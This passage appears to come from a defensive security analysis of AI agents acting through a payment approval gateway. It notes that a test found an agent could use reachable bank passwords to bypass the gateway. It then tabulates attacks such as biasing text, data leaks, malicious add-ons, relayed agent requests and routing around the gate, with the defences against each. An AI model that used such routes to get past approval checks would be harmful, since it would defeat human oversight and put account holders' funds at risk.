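The test does not show how often a model could escape from a sandbox in good condition, or whether it could get past a passkey check. It does suggest that the company should remove any bank passwords the agent can reach before giving it a task, because the agent could use them to bypass the gateway.

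### Attack classes and defences

The table assumes that each defence works as designed, except for the part the attack compromises. "Authentication" means proof of who approved a request or presented a token, and "isolation" means separating the agent from other systems, networks and credentials.

| Attack | Capabilities | Authentication | Effect binding | Expiry | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
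| Text that biases a decision | Limit the available choices | No | No | No | No |
| Private data in a permitted message | Limit the recipients | No | Helps if the approver sees the full message | No | Keeps some data out of reach |
| Malicious add-on | Limit what it can reach | No | No | Shortens its access | Limits the damage |
| Harm from several permitted calls | Help if they limit the total | No | No | Leaves less time, but does not clear memory | Helps if each task starts afresh |
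| Request through another agent | Help if the second agent uses only the requester's authority | Helps if a person must approve | Shows the approver the real action | No | Limits which agents can communicate |
| Compromised gateway | Help if the bank limits the gateway's credentials | Helps only if the bank checks it too | Helps only if the bank verifies the signature | No | Makes a takeover harder |
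| Stolen token | Limit what it can do | Helps if the token needs a private key | Limits it to one action | Limits its useful life | Makes theft harder |
| Weak enrolment or recovery | No | No, because the attacker can register as the approver | No | No | Keeps recovery messages from the agent |
| Link completed by the wrong person | No | Helps if the page checks for the named approver | Helps if it also covers the requesting session | Shortens the opportunity | No |
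| Route around the gate | Help if the agent holds no spare authority | No | No | No | Main defence |
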